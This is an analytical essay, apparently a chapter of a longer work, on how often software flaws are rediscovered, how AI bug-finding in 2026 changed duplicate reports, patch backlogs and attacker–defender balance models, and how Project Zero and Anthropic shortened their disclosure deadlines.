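Even the RAND figures do not fully agree with each other. If exploits faced a constant risk that gave them an average life of 6.9 years, outsiders would expose about 13 per cent of them each year, more than twice the 5.76 per cent that Ablon and Bogart report. This may be partly because 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, and because the two calculations used different sets of exploits. The 13 per cent rate is close to what Herr and colleagues found, so the studies may disagree less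 than they appear to from their headline figures.

In a blog post on the RAND report, Boeck objects that outsiders can't check the data, which came from an unnamed company with an interest in the result. The company also withheld 20 to 30 flaws as too sensitive. Boeck's more important objection is that the report was supposed to show how often two hostile governments find the same flaw, but Ablon and Bogart had no data from a second government and used the public as a substitute. They call this a weak assumption.

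None of the three studies could count finders who stayed silent. If a foreign spy agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and told no one, the flaw would still appear in the data as undiscovered.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Reports to the Linux kernel's security list increased sharply once many people were searching for bugs with AI. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the reports, as saying that the list received two or three a week around 2024, about ten a week in 2025, and five to ten a day by April 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. Every day, Tarreau wrote, the list also received reports of the same bug from two different people, which had never happened before.

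In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, Greg KH said that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project received more than one report of perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. The invalid reports, by contrast, each contained a different mistake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, also describes duplicate reports in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), and notes that more than one person runs the same tools.

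Bagnall's figure of a third is well above the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found across their four projects, and Samba's duplicates presumably arrive within weeks or months. The figure is an impression from one project, though, not a count. These accounts show that duplicates have become common in some heavily studied open-source software, but they don't provide a rate for software in general.

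Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models is hard to interpret as evidence of independent discovery. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one case, the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it. Yet VulnCheck, where Garrity works, later counted only two findings that the ledger marked as duplicates. Anthropic also explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of its reports repeated other findings of its own, which are not evidence of independent discovery.

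The ledger shows how long findings can wait. By Garrity's count, Anthropic had 23,019 possible flaws and had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers in about two months. At that pace, reporting the rest would take more than two years. Many are probably false alarms, but Garrity expects other people with AI tools to find many of the real ones in the meantime.

### Testing whether AI models find the same flaws

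Controlled tests show less overlap than the maintainers' accounts suggest. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo ran three models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3, on the same versions of three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. All three models found one of these, two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the other 100.

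*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws that an AI was already known to have found. Three models each had three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Claude Mythos. An attempt counted as a success only if the model correctly identified the bug's location, cause, trigger and likely effect. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's five successes covered three of the six bugs. Its 18 attempts cost about $61, or roughly $20 for each bug it found.

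*HoF-Bench* (2026) found that models could rediscover most of a set of real flaws that AI had found earlier, but only over multiple runs. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and using several different models helped further. The test made the task easier by giving the models the files that contained the flaws.

Duplicate findings can be frequent even when two single runs overlap little, because so many people are now running searches. If one search has a chance q of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one of n independent searches finds it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose q is 5 per cent for the photo viewer's flaw. One other search would probably miss it, but the chance that at least one search finds it would be about even with 14 searches and 92 per cent with 50. Someone whose model found a flaw that a second model missed therefore has little assurance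 that the finding will stay private.

But q varies from flaw to flaw. Most models can find some flaws easily, while other flaws may be too hard for any model of a given generation, no matter how often people run it. This is a problem for Rescorla's assumption that flaws are found in random order. An average rediscovery rate would therefore understate Marta's risk if her flaw is easy to find and overstate it if the flaw is hard to find.

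### What duplicates reveal about attackers

Rescorla's p_r is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, but duplicate reports show how often people who report flaws find the same ones. Attackers probably find many of these flaws too, since they can use the same published models on the same open-source code, and Google has caught state-backed groups asking its models to audit software. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that secrecy matters much less than it did, because an attacker who once had to wait for a published description can now ask a model to find the flaw.

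But people who report flaws also have reasons to converge on the same ones, and attackers may not share those reasons. Reporters may choose famous projects to build a reputation, try the newest model in the same week, and send in any flaw that seems real. An attacker needs only a few flaws that they can exploit in software a target uses. Attackers also have to sort real flaws from false alarms, which Valsorda considers the main bottleneck for both sides, so a criminal, like a maintainer, may leave a model's report of a flaw in Samba unread.

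If ten strangers report the same flaw in a week, Marta should assume that an attacker could find it easily, but not that one already has. If nobody else reports it, she learns less, because attackers don't send in reports. Duplicate reports are also poor evidence about closed software that few outsiders examine, and about flaws that took unusual skill to find.

A finding can also stop being private without anyone leaking the details, because a hint can be enough for someone else to find the flaw, though not independently. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpatched flaw was about, and whose AI agents used that hint to find it before the patch was public. In 2017, some experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint about a bug in a particular library was enough for them to find it. AI agents give that ability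 to many more people.

### Governments that keep findings

Intelligence agencies and police forces keep some findings secret so they can break into the devices of people they are investigating. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* argues that a modern intelligence service has to do this because so much of what it wants to know is on computers. In the United States, agencies decide jointly, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the vendor. Telling the vendor means losing the use of the flaw, though not always immediately, because some targets will be slow to install the patch.

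American officials have used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws they believe only the United States could find or exploit, perhaps because doing so requires rare mathematical skill or enormous computing power. In Rescorla's terms, they believe p_r, the probability that someone else will rediscover the flaw, is close to zero. If an agency is right about this, it can keep the flaw secret and use it to gather intelligence with almost no extra risk to the public.

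The main argument for keeping a vulnerability secret is that others rarely rediscover it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last long enough and others seldom find them, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one. Disclosure can also reveal how an agency works, and it wastes the effort spent building the exploit. Ablon and Bogart add that if software contains a great many flaws, fixing one gives users only modest protection, because an attacker can use another.

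The first argument against retention is the severity of the harm, since an agency that leaves a flaw open in a foreign target's computers also leaves it open at home, as in Anderson's example of Windows 2000. Trey Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that if rediscovery was as common as his study indicated, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more strictly. But in the study's October 2017 revision, Herr and his colleagues removed a calculation about the National Security Agency's stockpile, because nobody outside the agency knows how its flaws compare with the ones in public records.

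Someone can also steal a finding. The NSA held an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other stolen tools in April 2017. The following month, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but the victims had not installed it. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would probably have been unpatched when the exploit appeared.

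For an agency, p_r in Rescorla's condition should therefore include the chance of theft. If attackers have a 13 per cent chance of rediscovering a flaw and an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing it, they have about a 22 per cent chance of getting it. Theft may also do more damage than rediscovery, because the thief gets a finished exploit. Even if an agency is right that "nobody but us" can discover a flaw, others may still steal it and use it.

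The same leak is rare evidence of how often others find the flaws an agency holds. It contained five serious vulnerabilities, one of which someone else had already used in attacks, leading to a patch. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this 20 per cent rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection the five represent.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that because exploits last so long, an agency may need only a few spares for each important program and could report the other flaws it knows about. But a published flaw draws other researchers to the same part of the code, where they may find the ones the agency kept.

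The case for retaining any flaw that an AI model can find has weakened since 2017. A researcher who was not a specialist used a model to find the attack on HAWK, which required the kind of mathematics that agencies might have thought only they could do. A flaw's long survival is also no longer good evidence that it is safe to keep. An agency that had been secretly using the FFmpeg flaw since 2010 would have had sixteen years of evidence that nobody else could find it before a model found it.

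## Who gains when finding flaws becomes cheap

In one 2026 test, an AI model found bugs at a cost of about $20 each. People who report the flaws they find can buy searches at that price, and so can people who sell them. Two theoretical models predict whether attackers or defenders gain more as searches get cheaper. In Anderson's model, both gain equally. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's, attackers gain at first and defenders later. Both models assume that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In 2026 this assumption largely failed for open-source software, because AI found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

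### Anderson's model

Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, asked in 2002 whether publishing a program's source code, which makes its flaws easier to find, helps attackers or defenders more. The answer was that under ideal conditions it helps both equally. The argument has four steps:

1. Some bugs turn up quickly in tests and others rarely. If tests expose a particular bug at an average rate r, the chance that it is still hidden after t tests is e^(−rt).
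2. Developers test the program for a long time and remove each bug they find, so the obvious ones go first. Adding up the bugs that remain, the chance that the next test exposes one is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. As a rule of thumb, after 10,000 hours of testing the next bug takes about another 10,000 hours to find.
3. Suppose bugs now become λ times harder to find. An attacker who starts after the testing has finished succeeds less often, with a chance of K/(λt) per test.
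4. If the developers had faced the same difficulty from the start, their t tests would have done the work of only t/λ. They would have left more bugs behind, the two λs cancel, and the attacker's chance is K/t again.

The same reasoning applies when bugs become easier to find. With a tool that works ten times as fast, developers can spend 10,000 hours removing bugs that would once have taken up to 100,000 hours to find. An attacker with the same tool then needs at least 10,000 hours to find one of the remaining bugs, and so is no better off than before.

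Attackers keep an advantage even when both sides get equal help. Ahmed, the attacker in Anderson's earlier example, still needs only one flaw that Brian, the defender, has missed.

Anderson later spelled out the conditions in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The program must have enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as they find it. Real developers are slower. IBM, for instance, used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. Anderson's own team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing over which department was to blame.

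The cancellation also depends on both sides having had the tool from the start. AI bug-finders arrived after developers had tested most existing software with older methods. Suppose the company has tested the photo viewer for 10,000 hours when a tool ten times as fast appears. An attacker who gets the tool that day can find the next flaw in about 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. To make the attacker's search take 10,000 hours again, the company needs the equivalent of 100,000 hours of old-style testing. It has already done 10,000, and the remaining 90,000 would take 9,000 hours with the new tool. A company that can afford to run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once might finish in a day, while a volunteer without that budget might never finish. Until the defender catches up, the attacker has an advantage, even though Anderson's model predicts no lasting advantage for either side.

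### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, count the zero-days that an attacker can expect to hold. They suppose that the software has N flaws, that the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, and that the defenders' effort is enough to find D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defenders have not found it too. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

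min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defenders have missed. Suppose the photo viewer has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
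| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defenders have found half of the flaws, further searching by both sides helps the defenders. An attacker who searches a tenth as hard gets a tenth as many zero-days, but further searching still starts to help the defenders once they have found half of the flaws.

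Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When both armies are small, an attacker can mass troops at a gap in the defender's line. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to hold the whole border.

The prediction depends on a finite supply of flaws, whereas in Anderson's model developers always have rarer and rarer bugs left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the search. They write that the long-run picture would "decisively favor defense" if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

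Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that the two sides search independently is unfavourable to defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will find more of the same flaws, which defenders can then fix. Groß's experiments with Big Sleep and a fuzzer suggested an overlap of about 60 per cent. If defenders found six of an attacker's ten flaws, the attacker would keep four zero-days, instead of the nine in the first row of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, since attackers gain from more searching but may lose from more overlap.

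### Whether flaws run out

If finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply, people should find fewer in a given version of a program as it ages. In 2004, Rescorla looked for such a decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each. None showed a statistically significant downward trend. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that the supply was effectively endless. With so few flaws per program, though, a slow decline was also possible.

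Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which had better data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each of 140 flaws to the version that introduced it and found that 87 were already in the code when the study period began in 1998. Developers fixed 39 of the 87 in the first five release periods of about six months each, 33 in the next five and 15 in the last five. The decline was statistically significant but slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws.

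People may have found fewer old flaws because fewer were left or because they had stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter could not tell which, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues analysed a decade of flaws in open and closed software and found that circumstances outside the software affected how quickly people found flaws much more than the software's quality did.

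In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, covering 1,893 flaws in all. They concluded that both programs had become more secure over time, but found that today's programmers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so new code keeps adding flaws.

In 2026, AI searches found more flaws than ever in some of the software that people had already examined most. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the 271 flaws were presumably already in Firefox 148, only two releases earlier. The older model could therefore have run out of flaws it was able to find while many others remained. In practice,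 Garfinkel and Dafoe's N is the number of flaws that current tools can find, so a more capable model restarts the race to find them.

The Linux kernel shows a similar rise. According to TechSpot (2026), developers fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0, and more than 1,500 in 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The kernel's developers give CVE numbers to many routine fixes, and most of these flaws are minor or lie in obsolete code, so the kernel did not become more dangerous in proportion to the count.

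Neither example disproves depletion. Far more people and machines were searching in 2026 than in 2024, so the total number of flaws found could rise even if each successive search found fewer. To detect depletion, someone would have to search unchanged code repeatedly with the same model and budget and see whether later searches found fewer new flaws.

Developers can also remove flaws without finding them, by deleting the code that contains them. Earlier in 2026 the kernel's maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an obsolete way of sending data over telephone lines. This removed dozens of known flaws and any undiscovered ones in that code.

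AI may now also affect whether new code adds flaws faster than developers remove them. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, from April 2026, describes AI-written programs of the time as generally full of vulnerabilities. Such programs add more flaws unless developers also use AI to fix them before release.

### From a finding to a patch

A finding protects nobody while it is only in Marta's notebook. The company has to confirm it, write a patch and release it, and users have to install the patch. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks most of these steps for the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

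| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone has checked them | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Some of the reported findings are not among the confirmed ones. Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

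The first bottleneck is human review. Six security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. They confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of findings that are new flaws in need of a patch.

The second bottleneck is repair. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, or 14 per cent. It said the number was low because many reports were recent, it was probably missing some patches released without an announcement, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of all reported flaws. The two figures cover different severities, so they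 are not strictly comparable, but the share rose little, if at all, in the five months between them. Overload therefore seems to explain much of the low patch rate.

Repair is much faster when an organisation fixes its own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the dashboard showed patched for a year of open-source findings. A company that finds a flaw can assign staff to it the same day, whereas a volunteer maintainer first has to read and believe a stranger's report.

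The gap between finding and repairing flaws changes what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts. Suppose the attacker and the defenders each find 50 of the photo viewer's 100 flaws. In the model, the attacker has 25 zero-days, because the defenders have also found half of the attacker's flaws and every flaw they find counts as closed. If the defenders have patched only 12 per cent of their findings, they have closed six flaws. The attacker can expect to have found three of those, which leaves 47 that still work. The turning point also moves, because attackers lose ground only after defenders have patched half of all the flaws, however many they have found.

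### The unreported backlog and VulnCheck's count

Anthropic's list of unreported candidates grew from 21,423 in May to 32,879 in November, though the November figure also covers findings by more of Anthropic's models. In the five months between, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws. At that rate, it would need more than four years to report the rest, even if its models found nothing new. Garrity of VulnCheck had earlier estimated more than two years. Both estimates are rough.

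Garrity mainly questioned whether outsiders could follow what Anthropic was doing. He found that the ledger, the dashboard's public list of individual findings, had not changed in its first three weeks. Ten findings were missing even though Anthropic's own deadline for publishing them had passed, and the ledger gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them. It also omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw with a CVE number in Anthropic's first announcement of the project. The dashboard now includes it.

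VulnCheck has also counted fewer fixes than Anthropic. At first, Garrity found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published security advisories. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. These add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total, so the two sides disagree only about how many of the reported flaws maintainers had fixed.

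The difference of 412 probably arises because Anthropic reveals fixes after a delay. The dashboard's total of 629 covers every patch Anthropic knows about, but the ledger identifies a finding only after its disclosure window closes, usually some weeks after the patch. A flaw patched in late October could therefore count towards the 629 while still appearing in the ledger as merely reported. VulnCheck's lower count would then be accurate for the findings whose details Anthropic had released. By either count, at least about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

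### Publishing proof without the details

Findings are valuable to a thief while the flaws remain unfixed. By November, the security firms had confirmed 4,147 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after their review. Some were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many of the others. Maintainers had also received 4,458 reports of flaws with no known patch. Each finding describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and Anthropic, a security firm and the maintainer may each hold a copy. A thief would still have to turn most of the findings into exploits.

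Anthropic publishes a hash of each of these findings to show that it has them without revealing them. A hash function converts a document of any length into a short string, here 512 bits long. The same document always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the document from the string.

Anthropic discloses each finding in three stages. Before it tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After it sends the report, the ledger adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the name of the project, the type of flaw and normally the original document. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the hash in the ledger.

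Marta could do the same with her notebook. If she published its hash in March and the notebook in June, anyone could confirm that she had not changed a word in between, and Joel would have learned nothing useful from the hash in April. But the hash would not prove that the flaw was real, since she could also hash a mistaken notebook. It also would not stop someone from breaking into her office and photographing the pages. The ledger has the same limits, so it makes Anthropic more accountable but does not make the stored findings safer.

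The hashes have already revealed a problem with the counting, which included duplicates of Anthropic's own findings. After Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates, three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, were lower in November than in October. Outsiders can still see that the withdrawn entries existed because Anthropic never deletes a hash.

### How patches reveal flaws

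Suppose the company releases a new version of the photo viewer that rejects any caption longer than 64 characters. Anyone who compares it with the old version can see what changed and guess what happens when the old version loads a longer caption. The patch reveals most of what was in Marta's notebook. Users who install it are safe from the flaw, but those who don't are in more danger than before, because attackers no longer have to search the whole program.

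Security researchers have long worked out flaws from patches by hand. Brumley and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that software could do it. Given the unpatched and patched versions of five Microsoft programs, their system produced working exploits, usually within minutes. They warned that because Microsoft sent out updates gradually, the first people to receive a patch could use it to attack those still waiting.

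By 2026, attackers were using the same idea in tools such as exploit_agent. The best AI agent in the CyberBinGym tests also did better with access to the patched version, though it still failed three times out of four.

These examples show that attackers can automate the work, but not how long a typical user has before an attack begins. That time also depends on whether anyone wants to attack the program and how hard the flaw is to exploit. Even so, defenders can no longer count on having the weeks that an expert might once have needed to do the work.

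Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details of a flaw, to give users time to update. The delay protects users less if a model can work out many of those details from the patch. It still means attackers don't have a ready-made explanation during that time, which matters most when the patch is hard to interpret.

A patch can break a system that an organisation depends on, so Anderson considered it quite rational for many customers to wait before installing one. Cheaper searches also increase the number of patches to test. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A hospital that tests every patch before installing it would have had over five times as many to check, while attackers could have studied the same patches for hints about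 the flaws they fix.

### Organisations that patch slowly

A browser that updates itself may close the patch gap within days, while a factory controller may never receive a patch. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on older systems, especially internet-connected devices and industrial equipment, because many have no security team to update them and some cannot accept updates. A reader commenting on the essay adds that rules in safety-critical industries can prevent a company from installing a fix immediately.

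Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that defenders eventually win if both sides keep increasing their effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that this result does not apply to organisations that barely invest in defence. An organisation that installs patches late, or never, stays vulnerable however many flaws Google or Anthropic finds. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

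Murphy and Stone think such businesses were often making a reasonable bet. Skilled attackers have limited time and usually choose lucrative targets, so a small firm with poor security might escape attention for years. A shortage of skilled attackers, rather than of vulnerable targets, limited the number of attacks. AI undermines this bet by making each attack cheaper. If breaking into a dental practice takes $5,000 of labour and yields $2,000, the practice is fairly safe. If an AI agent can do it for $50, the practice becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed.

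A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes to attackers, so the same patch can help one user and harm another. A patch for a photo viewer protects a user whose copy updates overnight, but a dental practice that installs it six months later was perhaps safer when nobody knew about the flaw. As flaws become easier to find, developers release more patches, and both effects grow.

Organisations that are slow to patch can still protect themselves in other ways. Anthropic's advice to them includes secure default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, which can stop or expose an intruder who has already exploited a flaw. Schneier suggests that AI could also watch incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach software that nobody can patch. Suppliers can help by installing updates automatically, as browser makers do.

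### Exploited flaws in 2026

The yearly totals give a rough indication of who has gained so far. By mid-November 2026, the CVE catalogue had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 per cent. If the share really was steady, attackers had exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025.

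Changes in record-keeping alone would not produce this result. If AI had only filled the catalogue with trivial bugs that no attacker wanted, the number of exploited flaws would have stayed about the same and their share would have fallen to around 0.7 per cent. Either attackers exploited the new flaws about as often as the old ones, or they exploited more of the serious flaws that people would have found anyway.

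The figures do not show that cheap discovery caused the increase, because attackers also used AI to write exploits and defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. The count for 2026 may still rise, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw months after its publication. Twice as many exploited flaws also does not mean twice as much damage, since a flaw may affect anywhere from a handful of machines to millions.

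The totals also leave out much of what defenders gained. When Big Sleep and CodeMender stop a flaw from entering a release of Chrome, no user is exposed to it, and it may never receive a CVE number. If a company finds and fixes a flaw before any attacker finds it, the flaw appears in the catalogue only as one of the 98.6 per cent that nobody is known to have exploited. Nobody can tell from the catalogue how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited if defenders had not found them first.

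## Who should be told about a flaw, and when

A person who finds a flaw can choose who learns of it and when, but can't make maintainers write patches faster or users install them sooner. Under secrecy, Marta would tell only the company that makes the photo viewer and never publish the details. Under full disclosure, she would post her notebook on a public mailing list tonight. Under coordinated disclosure, she would tell the company now and publish after it releases a fix or a deadline passes, whichever comes first.

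### The case for each

Advocates of secrecy usually want finders to tell someone about a flaw. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, wanted vendors to announce flaws and patches but researchers to keep the working details to themselves. In his October 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, he attacked publishing step-by-step instructions for an exploit without regard to who might use them. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread across the internet that year through flaws that researchers had already described in public.

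Culp's best argument is that withholding the details of a flaw does defenders little harm, because an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works. An attacker needs those details to write an exploit. Some researchers said they published exploits to frighten people into patching. Culp replied that this had plainly failed, since the worms infected machines whose owners had ignored available patches.

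Schneier answered the next month in an essay, *Full Disclosure*. He wrote that before researchers began publishing their findings, vendors often ignored private reports, dismissed the flaws as theoretical or threatened to sue. Most of the harm from a flaw falls on users, so a vendor has little reason to hurry until the public finds out. On this view, private reports work only because the vendor knows that the finder could publish. Secrecy also keeps users from protecting themselves. Someone who knew about the photo viewer's flaw could stop opening strangers' photos until a patch arrived.

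CERT/CC has tried since 2000 to get the benefits of both. It tells the vendor privately, then publishes the flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. The case for coordination is strongest when several vendors share the flawed code. Suppose three other companies had copied the photo viewer's caption code. If the first company patched its viewer in May and the others patched theirs in July, attackers could study the first patch and use it to attack the other three viewers in June. A coordinator can warn all four companies and get them to agree on one release date for their patches.

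Each position depends on facts that can change. Culp's argument is weaker if attackers can work out the details of a flaw from its patch, and Schneier's argument is weaker if vendors would fix flaws without the threat of publication. Coordination requires everyone in the group to keep the flaw secret, and secrecy has to do more good than harm.

### What a deadline does to a vendor

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of how a disclosure deadline changes a vendor's behaviour. The vendor chooses when to release a patch, and a public body chooses how long to keep the flaw private. Releasing a patch sooner raises the vendor's costs but reduces users' losses. The vendor bears only part of those losses, for instance through lost sales.

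In a simplified version with invented figures, patching the photo viewer in t days costs the company $900,000/t, or $30,000 for a patch in 30 days and $15,000 for one in 60. Until the patch arrives, users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is private and $20,000 a day once it is public. The company bears a quarter of these losses.

Without a deadline, the company minimises its own costs, 900,000/t + 250t, and releases the patch after t = 60 days. If all the users' losses are counted, the total cost is 900,000/t + 1,000t, which is lowest at 30 days. A 30-day deadline would lead the company to release the patch then, because each extra day would save it less than $1,000 in development but cost it $5,000 as its share of the users' losses.

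| Finder publishes | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the patch | Day 60 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| On day 30 | Day 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| At once | Day 13 | $67,000 | $268,000 | $335,000 |

Full disclosure produces the fastest patch and by far the greatest harm. Arora and colleagues conclude that vendors typically patch later than is best for society, and that a public body can reduce the harm by shortening the time a flaw is kept private. They also found that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

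There is some evidence that vendors patch sooner when a flaw is made public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, and found that at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. The study measured the effect of actual publication rather than the threat of it, so it supports the reasoning behind disclosure deadlines but doesn't show how long they should be.

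AI changes two of the quantities in the example. If attackers rediscover flaws more often and users' private losses rise to $4,000 a day, the best date for the patch moves from day 30 to day 15. If instead AI cuts the cost of producing a patch by three quarters, the best date is also day 15. With both changes, it is between days 7 and 8. But the model assumes that the vendor can finish a patch sooner by spending more. A volunteer with a full-time job and 40 unread reports may have no way to go faster, and then the deadline only determines when attackers get the details.

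### From 90 days to 30

Google's Project Zero, which began work in 2014, made the 90-day deadline famous. It later added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a patch. Project Zero reported in 2022 that the average time vendors took to fix the flaws it found had fallen from about 80 days to 52 in three years, though its deadline was probably not the only reason.

In 2021 Project Zero adopted a policy called "90+30". Vendors had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and it then waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch.

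Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero was replacing its disclosure policy with "Full 90". Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, with no extra time for users to install the patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

One reason for the change is that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, its staff often exchanged several messages with a vendor over whether a flaw counted as fixed. They will still record whether vendors have fixed each flaw, but this will no longer affect the disclosure date, which makes the policy simple enough for both sides to automate.

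Project Zero had asked the vendors it reports to most often for their views. They objected mainly that an immediate cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a very short deadline would push engineers to fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious ones from other people, and that some vendors might stop trying because they knew they could not meet it. Project Zero responded with the gradual schedule. It still makes rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

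Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a bigger and faster cut. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the company's deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others. The company's reasons are that models can help write fixes and that a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. These match the two changes in the example above.

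| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Wait after a patch | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
| Extension | Only in rare cases | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Flaw already under attack | Google's separate policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

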